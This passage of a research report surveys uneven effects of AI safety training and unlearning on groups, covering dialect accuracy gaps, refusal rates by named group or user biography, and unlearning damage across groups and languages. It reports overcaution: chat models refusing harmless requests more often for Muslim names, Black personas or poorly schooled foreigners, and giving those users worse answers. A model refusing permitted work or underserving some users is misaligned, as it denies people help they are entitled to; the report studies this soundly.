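The way models split text into tokens explains little of the accuracy gap. AAE tweets needed slightly more tokens per word than their SAE versions. Yang then split the reasoning problems into single characters for nine instruction-trained models, which removes this difference in tokenization. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four.

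Yang also examined the gradient, the change to a model's weights that training on a text would produce. If a model learned mainly from meaning, the AAE and SAE versions of a problem should produce similar gradients. Their average similarity was 0.35, where 1 means the same direction. Two unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57, and an SAE problem with 15% of its characters deleted scored 0.36 against the original. The unrelated problems may have scored high partly because they share a format and standard phrases. The result still suggests that a base model doesn't automatically apply what it learns from SAE text to the same content in AAE.

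Comparing newer models with GPT-2 gives a rough check on how much safety training has widened the gap between dialects. In the GPT-2 study, the ratio of AAE to SAE perplexity was about 3 before detoxification. Yang used tweets from the same collection and found a typical ratio of 2.9 across more than twenty newer models, some of which had instruction and safety training. If modern safety training had an effect like that of strong GeDi, the ratio in those trained models should be much larger. A moderate effect could still be hidden, because better base models may have narrowed the gap while later training widened it, and because the 2.9 figure combines models with and without that training. The two studies also averaged their results differently.

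The gap also remains in stronger models. When told to reason step by step, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE. Across the instruction-trained models Yang compared, AAE reduced accuracy more than random typos and odd capitalisation did, even though those changes, unlike AAE, can damage the meaning.

### Standard endings for AAE sentences

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, published in July 2026, examines a different kind of loss, a model's failure to continue in the user's dialect. In the test described earlier, six instruction-trained models chose between SAE and AAE endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

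Most of the models chose SAE endings more often than AAE endings, even after an AAE beginning. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, chose the SAE ending about 60% of the time. The models' probabilities favored SAE most strongly in tweets with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Gemma 3 was the main exception, but that result may not be reliable. In a later test on 2,000 pairs from the same collection, it chose AAE endings 43% of the time before any correction, down from the 63% reported earlier. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, and the paper does not explain it.

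The study tested only which endings models favour, not whether they rewrite what users have written, as its title suggests. Gemini, a Google model, wrote the SAE endings, and people wrote the AAE ones. Language models may predict another model's text more easily than human text in any dialect, which would exaggerate the preference for SAE.

The researchers then reduced the preference without retraining. They averaged the difference between each model's hidden states for AAE and SAE versions of the same text, and added a small amount of this difference to the hidden states while the model ran. PPLM also shifts hidden states, but this method shifted them towards AAE. The models chose AAE endings after AAE beginnings 18 to 24 percentage points more often, and their choices after SAE beginnings changed by at most 3 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge and maths stayed within 2.5 points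 of the original.

The three native speakers of AAE on the research team compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from the adjusted models. They judged the adjusted version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in about 10%. They also found the adjusted text more natural and less exaggerated.

These models could therefore write better AAE than they normally did, so at least part of the loss comes from a tendency that developers can change rather than from missing knowledge. The experiment does not show where the tendency came from, because the researchers tested no base models. Training on web text that is overwhelmingly in SAE could produce it without any safety training.

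## Do chat models refuse harmless requests more often for some groups?

Some chat models refuse harmless requests more often for some groups, but the size of the gap depends more on the model than on the group. The widest measured gaps are in open models from 2023 and 2024, mostly from Meta's Llama family. Several other models refused so few harmless requests that a wide gap was hardly possible.

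A model without safety training rarely refuses anything, so any difference in refusals between groups must come almost entirely from later training or an outside filter. Tests of finished models are therefore better at showing whether these measures added a gap in refusals than whether they added one in accuracy or perplexity. They still can't show why a group's requests are refused more often. A model may learn to refuse in later training, but which requests it refuses may depend on associations it learned from web text, such as one between Muslim names and violence.

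### How refusal attaches to words

To train a chat model to refuse dangerous requests, a developer collects examples of them, pairs each with a refusal, and mixes these pairs with harmless requests and helpful answers. Training on this mix adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Developers often follow this with preference training, which rewards the model for refusing dangerous requests.

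The training examples of dangerous requests do not mark which part of a request made it dangerous. If most of the training requests that contain the word "kill" are dangerous, a model can learn to refuse whenever the word appears. Al Hasan and Biswas tested several models, including Llama 2. When asked "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a running program, Llama 2 refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

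The name of a group can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. If the training set has many hateful requests about Muslims and few ordinary ones, the model will learn to link the word "Muslim" with refusal. This is the sampling bias described earlier, but here it changes the model's own replies.

Developers also tend to treat a harmful answer as worse than a needless refusal. Suppose that training penalises a harmful answer ten times as heavily, and that p is the chance that a request is harmful. Refusing is then the better choice when

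10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a group's name doubles the model's implicit estimate of p, a borderline request might go from 6% to 12%, and the model would refuse it. A request for a recipe might go from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the model would still answer.

A model like this would treat groups equally on everyday requests but unequally on sensitive ones. This is consistent with Al Hasan and Biswas's results, in which Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.5% of the prompts in BOLD, which are the openings of Wikipedia sentences, but 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. It may also help explain why OpenAI's study of real ChatGPT requests found no significant difference in response quality between users with different names, since most everyday requests are far from borderline.

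### Requests that mention a group

The best-known evidence comes from Chehbouni and colleagues' study of Llama 2-Chat, which aimed to test the model on biases that Meta had already tried to remove. They took stereotypes from ToxiGen, which Meta had used to check the model's safety, and turned each into a harmless unfinished sentence. For example, the stereotype of Muslims as terrorists became "___ got into the plane to". They then put each of 56 names suggesting eight ethnic or religious groups in the blank of every sentence, which gave 1,792 prompts.

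Four models completed every prompt three times, and the researchers labelled all 21,504 replies by hand. Two people read each reply, and a third settled the roughly 6% of cases where they disagreed. One of the six labels, "harmful refusal", was for refusals whose explanation is itself harmful, usually because it mentions crime or violence that the prompt did not.

| Model | Answered | Answered in part | Failed to answer | Refused | Harmful refusal | Harmful answer |
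|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 91% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 74% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 75% | 4% | 1% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 55% | 1% | 0% | 35% | 9% | 0% |

Llama 1 refused none of the prompts, while the largest Llama 2-Chat model refused 44% in total. The Llama 2-Chat model gave ordinary refusals to 40% of the prompts with Muslim names and 26% of those with white names, and harmful refusals to 10% and 6%, respectively. It suggested an art class when the prompt was about John signing up his children for an activity, but when the prompt was about Mohammed, it said it could not suggest activities that promote violence, including violence towards children.

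The gap of 14 percentage points in ordinary refusals is too large to be sampling noise, since the model gave 768 replies for each of these two groups. But those replies covered only eight names per group, and the choice of name mattered. Llama 2-Chat 13B refused more often for Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima than for Shaheen and Jafar. For Black and Native American people, the researchers chose stereotypical names because many common ones are also common among white Americans, so the gaps for those two groups may be larger than they would be with typical names.

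The 44% figure is also a poor guide to everyday use, because every sentence came from a stereotype and some refusals were reasonable. One prompt asked why someone couldn't pronounce "Lululemon", a brand name. With the Japanese surname Tanaka, the question invites a joke about Asian accents, which the model declined to make, but with the name John it is only odd. Swapping a name can therefore change whether a refusal is appropriate. This could explain part of the gap in ordinary refusals, but it doesn't excuse the harmful ones.

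Al Hasan and Biswas's audit used prompts that name groups explicitly. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 11.52% of those about Latinos and 8.61% of all the harmless prompts in ToxiGen. In the Llama 2 study, by contrast, Jewish names drew almost as few refusals as white names. The two studies tested different models and also signaled group identity differently. Names such as David and Rachel are a less clear signal than the word "Jewish" because many people who are not Jewish have them.

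Chance is unlikely to explain the figure for Jewish people, which has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The figure counts only harmless prompts, so a larger share of toxic prompts doesn't explain it either. The composition adjustment, which corrects for that share, would change this model's overall refusal rate for any group by only about one point. The prompts were not matched across groups, which is a more serious objection. Harmless statements about Jewish people may mention persecution or politics more often than those about other groups, and the model may be reacting to those subjects.

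Other models refused far fewer of the same prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 3.3% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, Mistral-7B 1.3% and DeepSeek-R1-32B 0.6%. Even if all of DeepSeek-R1-32B's refusals concerned one group, that group's refusal rate would not reach 16%. A model can refuse few harmless requests and still refuse harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-32B refused only 0.2% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and complied with none of the harmful ones, although DeepSeek-R1-32B complied with about 16% of the harmful ones.

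A model may also refuse because a request asks how a member of some group would think. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models how, for example, "a Black person" would label a text. They used 15 personas, nine wordings and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. Refusals were most common for the Black persona, at 14.7% on average, followed by the white persona at 12.3%. The rate was about 8% for each of the transgender woman, Muslim and transgender man personas, and 4.3% for the man persona.

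The white persona had the second-highest refusal rate, which suggests that any mention of race raises refusals, not only the mention of a minority. Models also refused 14.7% of the questions about offensiveness but only 1.4% of those about whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the refusals are defensible, because asking what a Black person would find offensive treats a whole group as having one opinion. The refusal count may also be too high, because it included every reply that began with "No," even though that could be the start of an answer to the questions that began with "Would a".

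Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also measured how much each factor influenced refusals. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. They concluded that earlier research had overestimated the effect of personas. That seems a fair warning against generalising from one model, but an effect that is small on average can still be large in the few models that refuse often. The Llama models with high refusal rates refused 48% of the time with the Black persona and 41% with the white persona.

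### Requests from different users

Besides mentioning a group in the task itself, as in the cases so far, a prompt can indicate the user's own group, either because the user states it or through how the user writes. Haq and Saldías compared these two signals by having Gemma 3 finish 2,201 sentences from BOLD in each of six conditions, one of which used Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore.

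| Biography | Dialect of the instruction | Refused or evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Black man, sales executive | SAE | 28.9% |
| White man, sales executive | SAE | 20.7% |
| Singaporean man, sales executive | SAE | 18.8% |
| None | AAE | 5.4% |
| None | SAE | 4.5% |
| None | Singlish | 0.8% |

Compared with the plain SAE instruction, the white user's biography raised the rate by 16 percentage points and the Black user's by 24. Stating that the user is Black rather than white therefore adds about 8 points. The Singaporean user fared slightly better than the white user, so the pattern is not a simple penalty for minorities.

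Haq and Saldías also report that stating a Black identity raised the odds of refusal by 400%. In the raw counts, the odds were about 60% higher than for the white user. The larger figure comes from a regression that estimates the odds for a single prompt. Such estimates can be much higher than the raw ratio when most prompts have the same outcome in every condition, as about two thirds did here.

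The prompts were fragments such as "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as", so it is understandable that the model often asked for the full prompt. But every user sent the same fragments, so they cannot explain why the model asked Black users more often. When the models did answer, quality hardly differed. Answers to the Black user scored 0.008 lower than answers to the white user on a measure of similarity to the Wikipedia text, where a typical score was about 0.88.

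The low refusal rate for AAE probably reflects the missing biography more than the dialect. No condition combined a biography with AAE, so the results don't show whether dialect changes how the model treats a user who says he is Black. They are also weak evidence about users who write their whole request in AAE, because only the instruction was in dialect and the sentence to complete was always in SAE. Haq and Saldías tested one other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it refused nothing in any condition.

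A user's education and nationality can affect how often a model refuses, as well as race. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it did not choose an answer. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused 3.6% of the questions when there was no biography and 10.9% when the biography described a foreigner with little schooling. The rate was 3.0% for Americans with little schooling and 3.8% for highly educated foreigners, so neither trait alone had this effect.

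Claude refused some of these users basic information that it gave to others. When a user from a Russian village asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude declined to answer and offered to talk about fishing or folk music. It answered correctly when the user had a different biography or none.

Many of the biographies were caricatures, and a language model had written most of them. The villager's was in broken English, so the result could reflect his language as much as his background. Poole-Dayan and colleagues partly addressed this with pairs of biographies that used very similar language and listed the same hobbies but differed in education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for an educated Iranian and 69.3% for an Iranian with little schooling. For the matching Americans, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. This is good evidence that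 what users say about their background can affect how accurately a model answers them.

It is less clear that safety training was responsible. In some replies, Claude spoke as if it were the person in the biography. Asked how to beat inflation, it answered in simple English that people in its village did not worry about such things. Claude seems to have mistaken the biography for a role to play, rather than held back an answer to avoid harm. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make a model less likely to answer people it might mislead, but they had no version of Claude without that training for comparison.

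The other two models in the study did not have this problem. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2% of the questions for every type of user, and Llama 3-8B refused foreign users with little schooling slightly less often than users without a biography. Both were still less accurate for some users, so a model can give a group worse answers without refusing its questions more often.

Few people state their background before asking a question, but chat services increasingly remember details from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, as both research teams point out. A user who mentions his background once could therefore get worse answers for months without knowing why.

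### Which hateful requests models refuse

If a group's name makes a model more likely to refuse, the model should also refuse more hateful requests about that group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with 800 templates for requests to demean a group. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template and gave the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. A model that ignored which group was named would refuse all versions of a template equally often.

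Gemini, Llama and GPT-4o all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. When the target was a nationality, requests about Mexicans were always among the three most refused, and requests about Americans, Canadians and French people were consistently near the least refused. Gemini and Llama refused more often for transgender people than for men and women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

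These results don't quite fit the usual picture of under-protection, because the groups with the weakest protection were mostly majorities or groups that attract little public hostility, at least in the United States. A hateful text about Canadians probably does less damage than one about Muslims, so equal refusal rates may not be the right goal. But a developer would normally want the model to refuse requests to demean people, whatever their group, and the uneven refusal rates show that the models were reacting partly to which group was targeted and not only to what was requested.

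Models also refused more often for some combinations of groups. When Khorramrouz and Levy added a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate, the rate often rose substantially. But adding "men" or "women" to a group with a high refusal rate usually gave a rate between those of the two groups alone.

The refusal rates are more reliable than the study's other measures. Human annotators almost always agreed with the automated labels for full refusals, but they agreed much less often on whether a reply complied fully or complied but added a disclaimer.

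Llama 3.1 70B refused hateful requests about Jewish people especially often, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts about them most. We would expect both results if the word "Jewish" made refusal more likely whatever the request. Such a model would not distinguish hate from ordinary talk any better for this group than for others. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in size and the studies used different prompts. The ranking of harmful compliance by Llama-3.1-8B described earlier counts against this explanation, but that ranking is unreliable.

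Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models generally protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but their figures support this mainly for one model. Airavata complied with 9.0% of the harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities, about twice its overall rate of 4.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, compliance rates for prompts about disabled people were among the lowest of any group. The audit gives developers a reason to test protection for disabled people, but it doesn't show that this protection is weaker in every model.

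### Do newer models still do this?

Refusals of harmless requests have fallen sharply in some model families. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models how a given persona would rate a text's offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, Llama 3 8B 23%, Llama 3.1 8B 6% and Llama 3.2 3B 0.1%. The refusal rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 17% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. Refusals rose in Google's Gemma, from 0.2% in the first-generation 7-billion-parameter model to 13% in the second-generation 9-billion-parameter model.

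Al Hasan and Biswas's results for Llama do not fit well with their description of refusal behaviour as stable within a model family. On harmless ToxiGen prompts, the refusal rate was 6.6% for Llama 2 7B, 17.1% for Llama 3 8B, 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. On BOLD, it fell with each generation, from 8.9% to almost zero. An audit of one version is therefore a poor guide to the next, and most of the gaps described above were found in models that their developers have since replaced.

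When a model refuses fewer prompts overall, the gap between groups in percentage points usually shrinks too. If a model refuses 40% of prompts about one group and 26% about another, and those rates fall to 2% and 1.3%, the gap drops from 14 points to 0.7. The model may still be just as biased in relative terms, but far fewer people are refused an answer because of it.

The main public evidence on the leading models of 2026 comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, it describes the model's over-refusal rate as "among the lowest" of any recent model. Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, although Anthropic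 found that it gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

These results suggest that wide gaps like those in Llama 2-Chat are now unlikely across large sets of harmless prompts. As with filters, though, a low overall rate can hide a high rate for a group that few prompts mention. If a model refuses 50 of 10,000 harmless prompts, its overall rate is 0.5%, but if 20 of those refusals are among the 200 prompts that mention Muslims, the rate for those prompts is 10%. To rule this out, a developer would need to publish each group's refusal rate and the number of prompts it is based on.

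## Does unlearning harm some of the groups a model should still serve?

Unlearning can harm the remaining members of a group when most of the deleted data come from that group. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deleted people's pictures from the training data of image classifiers. No published study appears to have tested whether unlearning toxic text or dangerous knowledge weakens a language model more for some dialects or identities. The closest tests compare languages, and one found that losses differed greatly between them.

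### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods train the model further on an objective with two parts. In the version that Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, take as their starting point,

total loss = −α × loss on the forget set + β × loss on the retain set

Training lowers the total, and because the first term has a minus sign, this raises the loss on the forget set and makes the model worse at producing that material. The second term holds down the loss on what the developer wants to keep. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms, and Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues set both to 1. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so too much training can ruin the model. Some methods therefore add a term that keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

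The loss on the retain set is an average, which can hide damage to a small group. Suppose that 2% of the retain set is in African American English (AAE) and the rest is in Standard American English (SAE). If unlearning raises the loss by 1.5 nats per token on the AAE text and by 0.01 on the SAE text, the average rises by

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

Perplexity on the AAE text more than quadruples, but perplexity on the whole retain set rises by only 4%. If the forget and retain losses are weighted equally, this change improves the objective whenever it raises the loss on the forget set by more than 0.04. The objective doesn't depend on the model's performance for a group that is missing from the retain set, so that group has no protection.

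Overall scores can be a poor guide to fairness in practice too. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) removed training examples one at a time from a simple model that predicts people's incomes. The resulting changes in fairness and in overall test loss were only weakly correlated (−0.11).

### Deleting data from one group

Much research on unlearning concerns privacy, because European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that wealthier and more educated people are more likely to request deletion. Each deletion leaves the model with fewer examples of people like the requester, so it may become less accurate for others in the same group who did not ask.

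De Min and colleagues tested this with image classifiers on three datasets. In each, they deleted half the training images of one group and retrained the classifier from scratch on the rest. This is called exact unlearning, and researchers judge faster methods against it. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new images of the affected group.

| Task | Affected group | Before deletion | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting |
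|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (CelebA) | Blond men | 40.6% | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Type of bird (Waterbirds) | Waterbirds on land | 56.6% | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Age (FairFace) | African Americans aged 20 to 29 | 71.2% | 58.7% | 69.6% |

Retraining without the deleted data lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points for the affected group, but by at most 1.2 points overall. Such retraining removes all influence of the deleted data, so the harm does not depend on a flawed unlearning method.

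Small groups were the most vulnerable. In another test, De Min and colleagues deleted up to 90% of the images of blond men and of non-blonde women. Accuracy fell by about 20 points for the men, whose share of the data dropped from 0.8% to 0.1%, but only slightly for the women, whose share dropped from 44% to 7%.

The remedy in the last column of the table is to show the remaining images of the affected group more often during retraining. Each image gets the weight

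weight = number of images in its group before deletion ÷ number after deletion

For example, suppose a group has 1,000 of 10,000 images, and 500 of the group's images are deleted. The group's share of the data falls to 5.3%. Giving each of its remaining images a weight of 2 restores its share of the training to 10%.

Reweighting recovered all of the loss on CelebA and most of it on FairFace, but less than a third on Waterbirds. Reweighting can restore a group's share of the training, but it can't replace the variety lost when images are deleted. The affected group in Waterbirds had fewer than 60 training images even before deletion, and De Min and colleagues suggest that the classifier memorised the few that remained.

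Retraining large models takes too much computation, so the researchers also tested faster, approximate methods. Three existing methods left accuracy for blond men at 30–36%, and adding reweighting raised it to 35–43%. The researchers then developed their own method, MIU, which makes the classifier's internal features for the deleted images less informative about which group each image belongs to. With reweighting, MIU came within 3 points of the original group accuracy on all three datasets.

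High accuracy for a group can also mean that a method has forgotten too little. On FairFace, one existing method kept group accuracy at 69.4% without reweighting, but it still correctly classified 74% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 58% after retraining. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that standard tests of unlearning in language models understate the privacy risk to minority groups because they delete data at random. Developers therefore need to check both forgetting and retained capability for each group.

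The remedy requires a group label for every training image, which developers often lack. De Min and colleagues also tested only classifiers, so the remedy may not work as well for models that generate text.

Deleting a minority's data can narrow the gap in error rates between groups. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested unlearning on simple models that predict outcomes such as income or reoffending. On the income data, ordinary unlearning methods made error rates more equal between racial groups even when all the deletions came from the minority. The researchers suggest that removing outliers can have this effect.

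They also developed an unlearning method for models trained with a fairness penalty. Most earlier methods assume that each person contributes a separate term to the loss, but a fairness penalty compares people across groups, so deleting one person's data changes many terms. Their method corrects for this and produced models close in fairness to fully retrained ones. They warn that without such a correction, worse service for a group could lead more of its members to request deletion, which would make the service even worse.

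### Unbalanced requests in multimodal models

*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to models that answer questions about images. Its benchmark, FAIRGET, has 4,000 invented people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 40,000 generated pictures of them and about 225,000 questions and answers. The researchers trained models on half of the people, made the models forget some of that half, and used the other half to test for bias.

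In one test, researchers deleted half of the men with right-wing politics, then measured how much the model's guesses about the politics of unfamiliar people differed between men and women. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the gap was 4.25 points before deletion and 30.42 points after retraining without the deleted men. Yet the model answered questions about the retained people as well as before, with 67.6% correct compared with 67.2%.

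Perfect unlearning can create such a gap. If half of the men in the data are right-wing and half of those right-wing men are deleted, only a third of the remaining men are right-wing. A model trained on the remaining data will learn that men are less likely to be right-wing than women, which was not true in the original data.

Orsingher and colleagues developed a method called FAUN to prevent this without needing group labels. It adds the average internal state for a forgotten person to the state for a retained person, then trains the model to give the retained person's answer. This teaches the model to ignore the signal that identifies the forgotten person. Before adding that signal, FAUN removes the parts that are strongest across the whole forget set, since these are likely to reflect the group rather than the individual.

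This removal reduced the gap in the test with right-wing men from 23 points to less than 1. But the model still answered 35% of questions about the forgotten people correctly, compared with 17% after retraining. Its score on the retained people fell to 58%, and it also became worse at answering questions about images in general.

FAUN's advantage over other methods is also less consistent than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction compares a gap of 6.35 points for FAUN with 25.19 for SimNPO, a leading unlearning method, but these figures come from different tests. On Idefics3-8B, the second model tested, the gap was 1.02 points for FAUN and 25.19 for SimNPO when the deleted people were right-wing men. When they were adults with low net worth, FAUN's gap was larger, at 6.35 points compared with 4.90 for SimNPO.

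FAIRGET provides good evidence that unbalanced deletion can change what a model assumes about a group. It is weaker evidence about what the model can still do, because no model can reliably infer a stranger's politics or wealth from a photograph. An equal rate of guesses for men and women does not show that the model is equally useful to both.

### When CLIP forgets a whole group

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, tried to remove a whole group from CLIP, the model described earlier that places images and texts in one mathematical space. They used it to sort nearly 20,000 CelebA faces into young women, young men, old women and old men. For each face, CLIP chose the closest of four descriptions, such as "a photo of a young woman". The researchers then tried three ways of making it forget young women:

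- Prompt erasure replaces the description of a young woman with zeros, so CLIP never chooses it.
- Prompt reweighting does the same, but first blends that description into the other three, giving most weight to the most similar.
- The refusal vector method finds the direction in which the average young woman's face differs from the average of the other faces, and removes it from every face and description.

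The table shows the accuracy for each group with one version of CLIP, worked out from the changes and averages that the researchers report.

| Method | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 92% | 26% | 45% |
| Prompt erasure | 0% | 93% | 97% | 45% |
| Prompt reweighting | 0% | 78% | 96% | 74% |
| Refusal vector | 64% | 63% | 26% | 11% |

Haruna and colleagues describe the 71-point rise for old women under prompt erasure as a transfer of bias, but for old women it is an improvement. CLIP had been labelling most of them as young, and it labelled them correctly once that option was removed. The harm falls on young women, because CLIP presumably now labels most of them as old.

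The other two methods did harm groups the model should still serve. Prompt reweighting lowered accuracy for young men by 14 points, and by 19 and 26 points in the other two versions of CLIP. Average accuracy across the three retained groups still rose from 55% to 83%, because accuracy rose so much for old women and old men. The refusal vector lowered accuracy by 30 points for young men and 34 for old men, while CLIP still recognised most young women.

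The researchers conclude that complete forgetting makes the model less fair, because the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy grew from 73 points to 96 or 97. But this gap includes young women, for whom accuracy was supposed to fall to zero. Among the three retained groups, the gap shrank from 67 points to 52 with prompt erasure and to 22 with prompt reweighting.

CLIP's geometry explains why the predictions moved to old women. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they are the same. The average young woman's face has a similarity of 0.945 to the average old woman's, but only 0.885 to the average young man's. So when CLIP can no longer predict "young woman", the next closest description is usually "old woman".

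Haruna and colleagues also argue that methods like the refusal vector cannot make a model forget a group completely when that group's average face points in nearly the same direction as the average of the retained groups. Here the similarity between the two averages is 0.929. In a simplified case where a method removed the forgotten group's average direction entirely, the retained average would lose a share of its squared length equal to the similarity squared, which is 0.929² ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

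The refusal vector removes only the direction in which the averages differ, so this calculation does not prove that the method must fail. The researchers' analysis shows only that the results are consistent with earlier work on linear erasure, although they say in their introduction that they prove a limit on forgetting. Their argument concerns whether forgetting can be complete, not whether harm to other groups is unavoidable. In their experiment, prompt erasure made the model forget young women completely without lowering accuracy for any retained group.

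None of the three methods retrains CLIP, and two of them only change the descriptions it can choose from. The experiment is good evidence about which categories a classifier picks instead when one is removed, but much weaker evidence about the methods developers use to unlearn material in large language models.

### Dangerous knowledge in different languages

The studies above deleted people's data or a category of people. A developer who wants a safer model would instead delete harmful material, such as instructions for making weapons. The closest test of how this affects different groups compares speakers of different languages. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) used school chemistry as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and questions on history and law as the material to keep.

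They used RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal states for forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps its states for retain-set text close to the original. Both sets contained only English, Spanish and Portuguese text. They applied RMU at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and tested the model in seven languages. The table gives its accuracy on history and law.

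| Language | Used in unlearning | Before | Layer 2 | Layer 9 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 84% | 63% | 77% | 79% |
| Spanish | Yes | 66% | 43% | 63% | 64% |
| Portuguese | Yes | 58% | 36% | 56% | 59% |
| German | No | 58% | 1% | 49% | 56% |
| French | No | 63% | 10% | 57% | 60% |
| Hindi | No | 23% | 0% | 20% | 24% |
| Italian | No | 62% | 0% | 61% | 59% |

Unlearning at any of the three layers cut chemistry accuracy to 2% or less in every language. But unlearning at layer 2 also destroyed nearly all the model's ability to answer history and law questions in the languages missing from the retain set. Accuracy fell by 57 points in German and 21 in English, a difference of 36 points. Unlearning at layer 9 or 16 avoided most of this damage. Li and colleagues explain that early layers handle features specific to each language, while middle layers represent meaning in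 a form that languages share.

These results show that a developer can greatly reduce an uneven loss without weakening the unlearning. The unlearning method also matters, not just the layer. When the researchers applied SimNPO to an early layer, average accuracy on history and law stayed at 55%, compared with 22% for RMU. The scores may overstate how fragile a model's knowledge is. Llama answered only 5% of the English history and law questions correctly before the researchers trained it on these subjects, and recently learned answers may be easier to lose.

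Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found smaller side effects when they made Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, forget two invented authors. They ran the unlearning separately in each of ten languages and measured perplexity on ordinary web text in all ten. Unlearning in English raised perplexity by 0.55 on average, and most in Indonesian (0.71). Unlearning in Farsi raised it by 1.44 on average, and most in Farsi itself (2.57). In four of the ten experiments, the largest rise was in a language other than the one used for unlearning, so a developer who checks only the unlearning language could miss the worst damage.

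Unlearning can also leave some languages less protected. Aya forgot the authors mostly in the language used for unlearning. *μ²-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 generally forgot more effectively in languages with plenty of training data, though results for Gemma 3 were mixed. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) say in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* that including every language in the forget set increases damage to unrelated capabilities. They instead propose choosing a few languages from which forgetting will spread to the rest.

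### Toxic text, dialects and identities

Any claim that unlearning harmful material would weaken a language model more for some dialects or identities is an inference from these studies and from research on other interventions. The inference is strongest for toxic text. A developer would probably choose the forget set with a toxicity classifier or human labels, and both wrongly mark some harmless AAE and identity terms as toxic. Raising the loss on that text would make the model worse at predicting the dialect and identity terms as well as the abuse, unless the retain set contained enough ordinary examples of the dialect and terms. None of the four methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* raises the loss on a forget set, so their uneven effects on GPT-2 are only indirect evidence about unlearning.

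Unlearning dangerous knowledge seems less likely to cause an uneven loss, because technical text about weapons is unlikely to contain much AAE or to focus on particular groups. The greater risk would be a retain set written entirely in SAE, which would put AAE in the same position as German in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The loss would probably be smaller, since AAE has far more in common with SAE than German has with English.

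Unlearning stereotypes carries a different risk, because the forget set contains the names of the groups the developer wants to protect. In a second experiment, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained Aya to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a stereotype about a nationality. Training in English made stereotyped answers less common in all ten languages. But the model also tended to give neutral answers to unrelated questions unless the training included a term that kept it close to its original behaviour on general questions. Even with that term, a model could learn to answer "Unknown" whenever a question mentions certain nationalities. A developer could check for this by asking harmless questions about each nationality, such as which languages its people speak, before and after unlearning.

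## What happens to pictures of people when nudity is removed from an image model?

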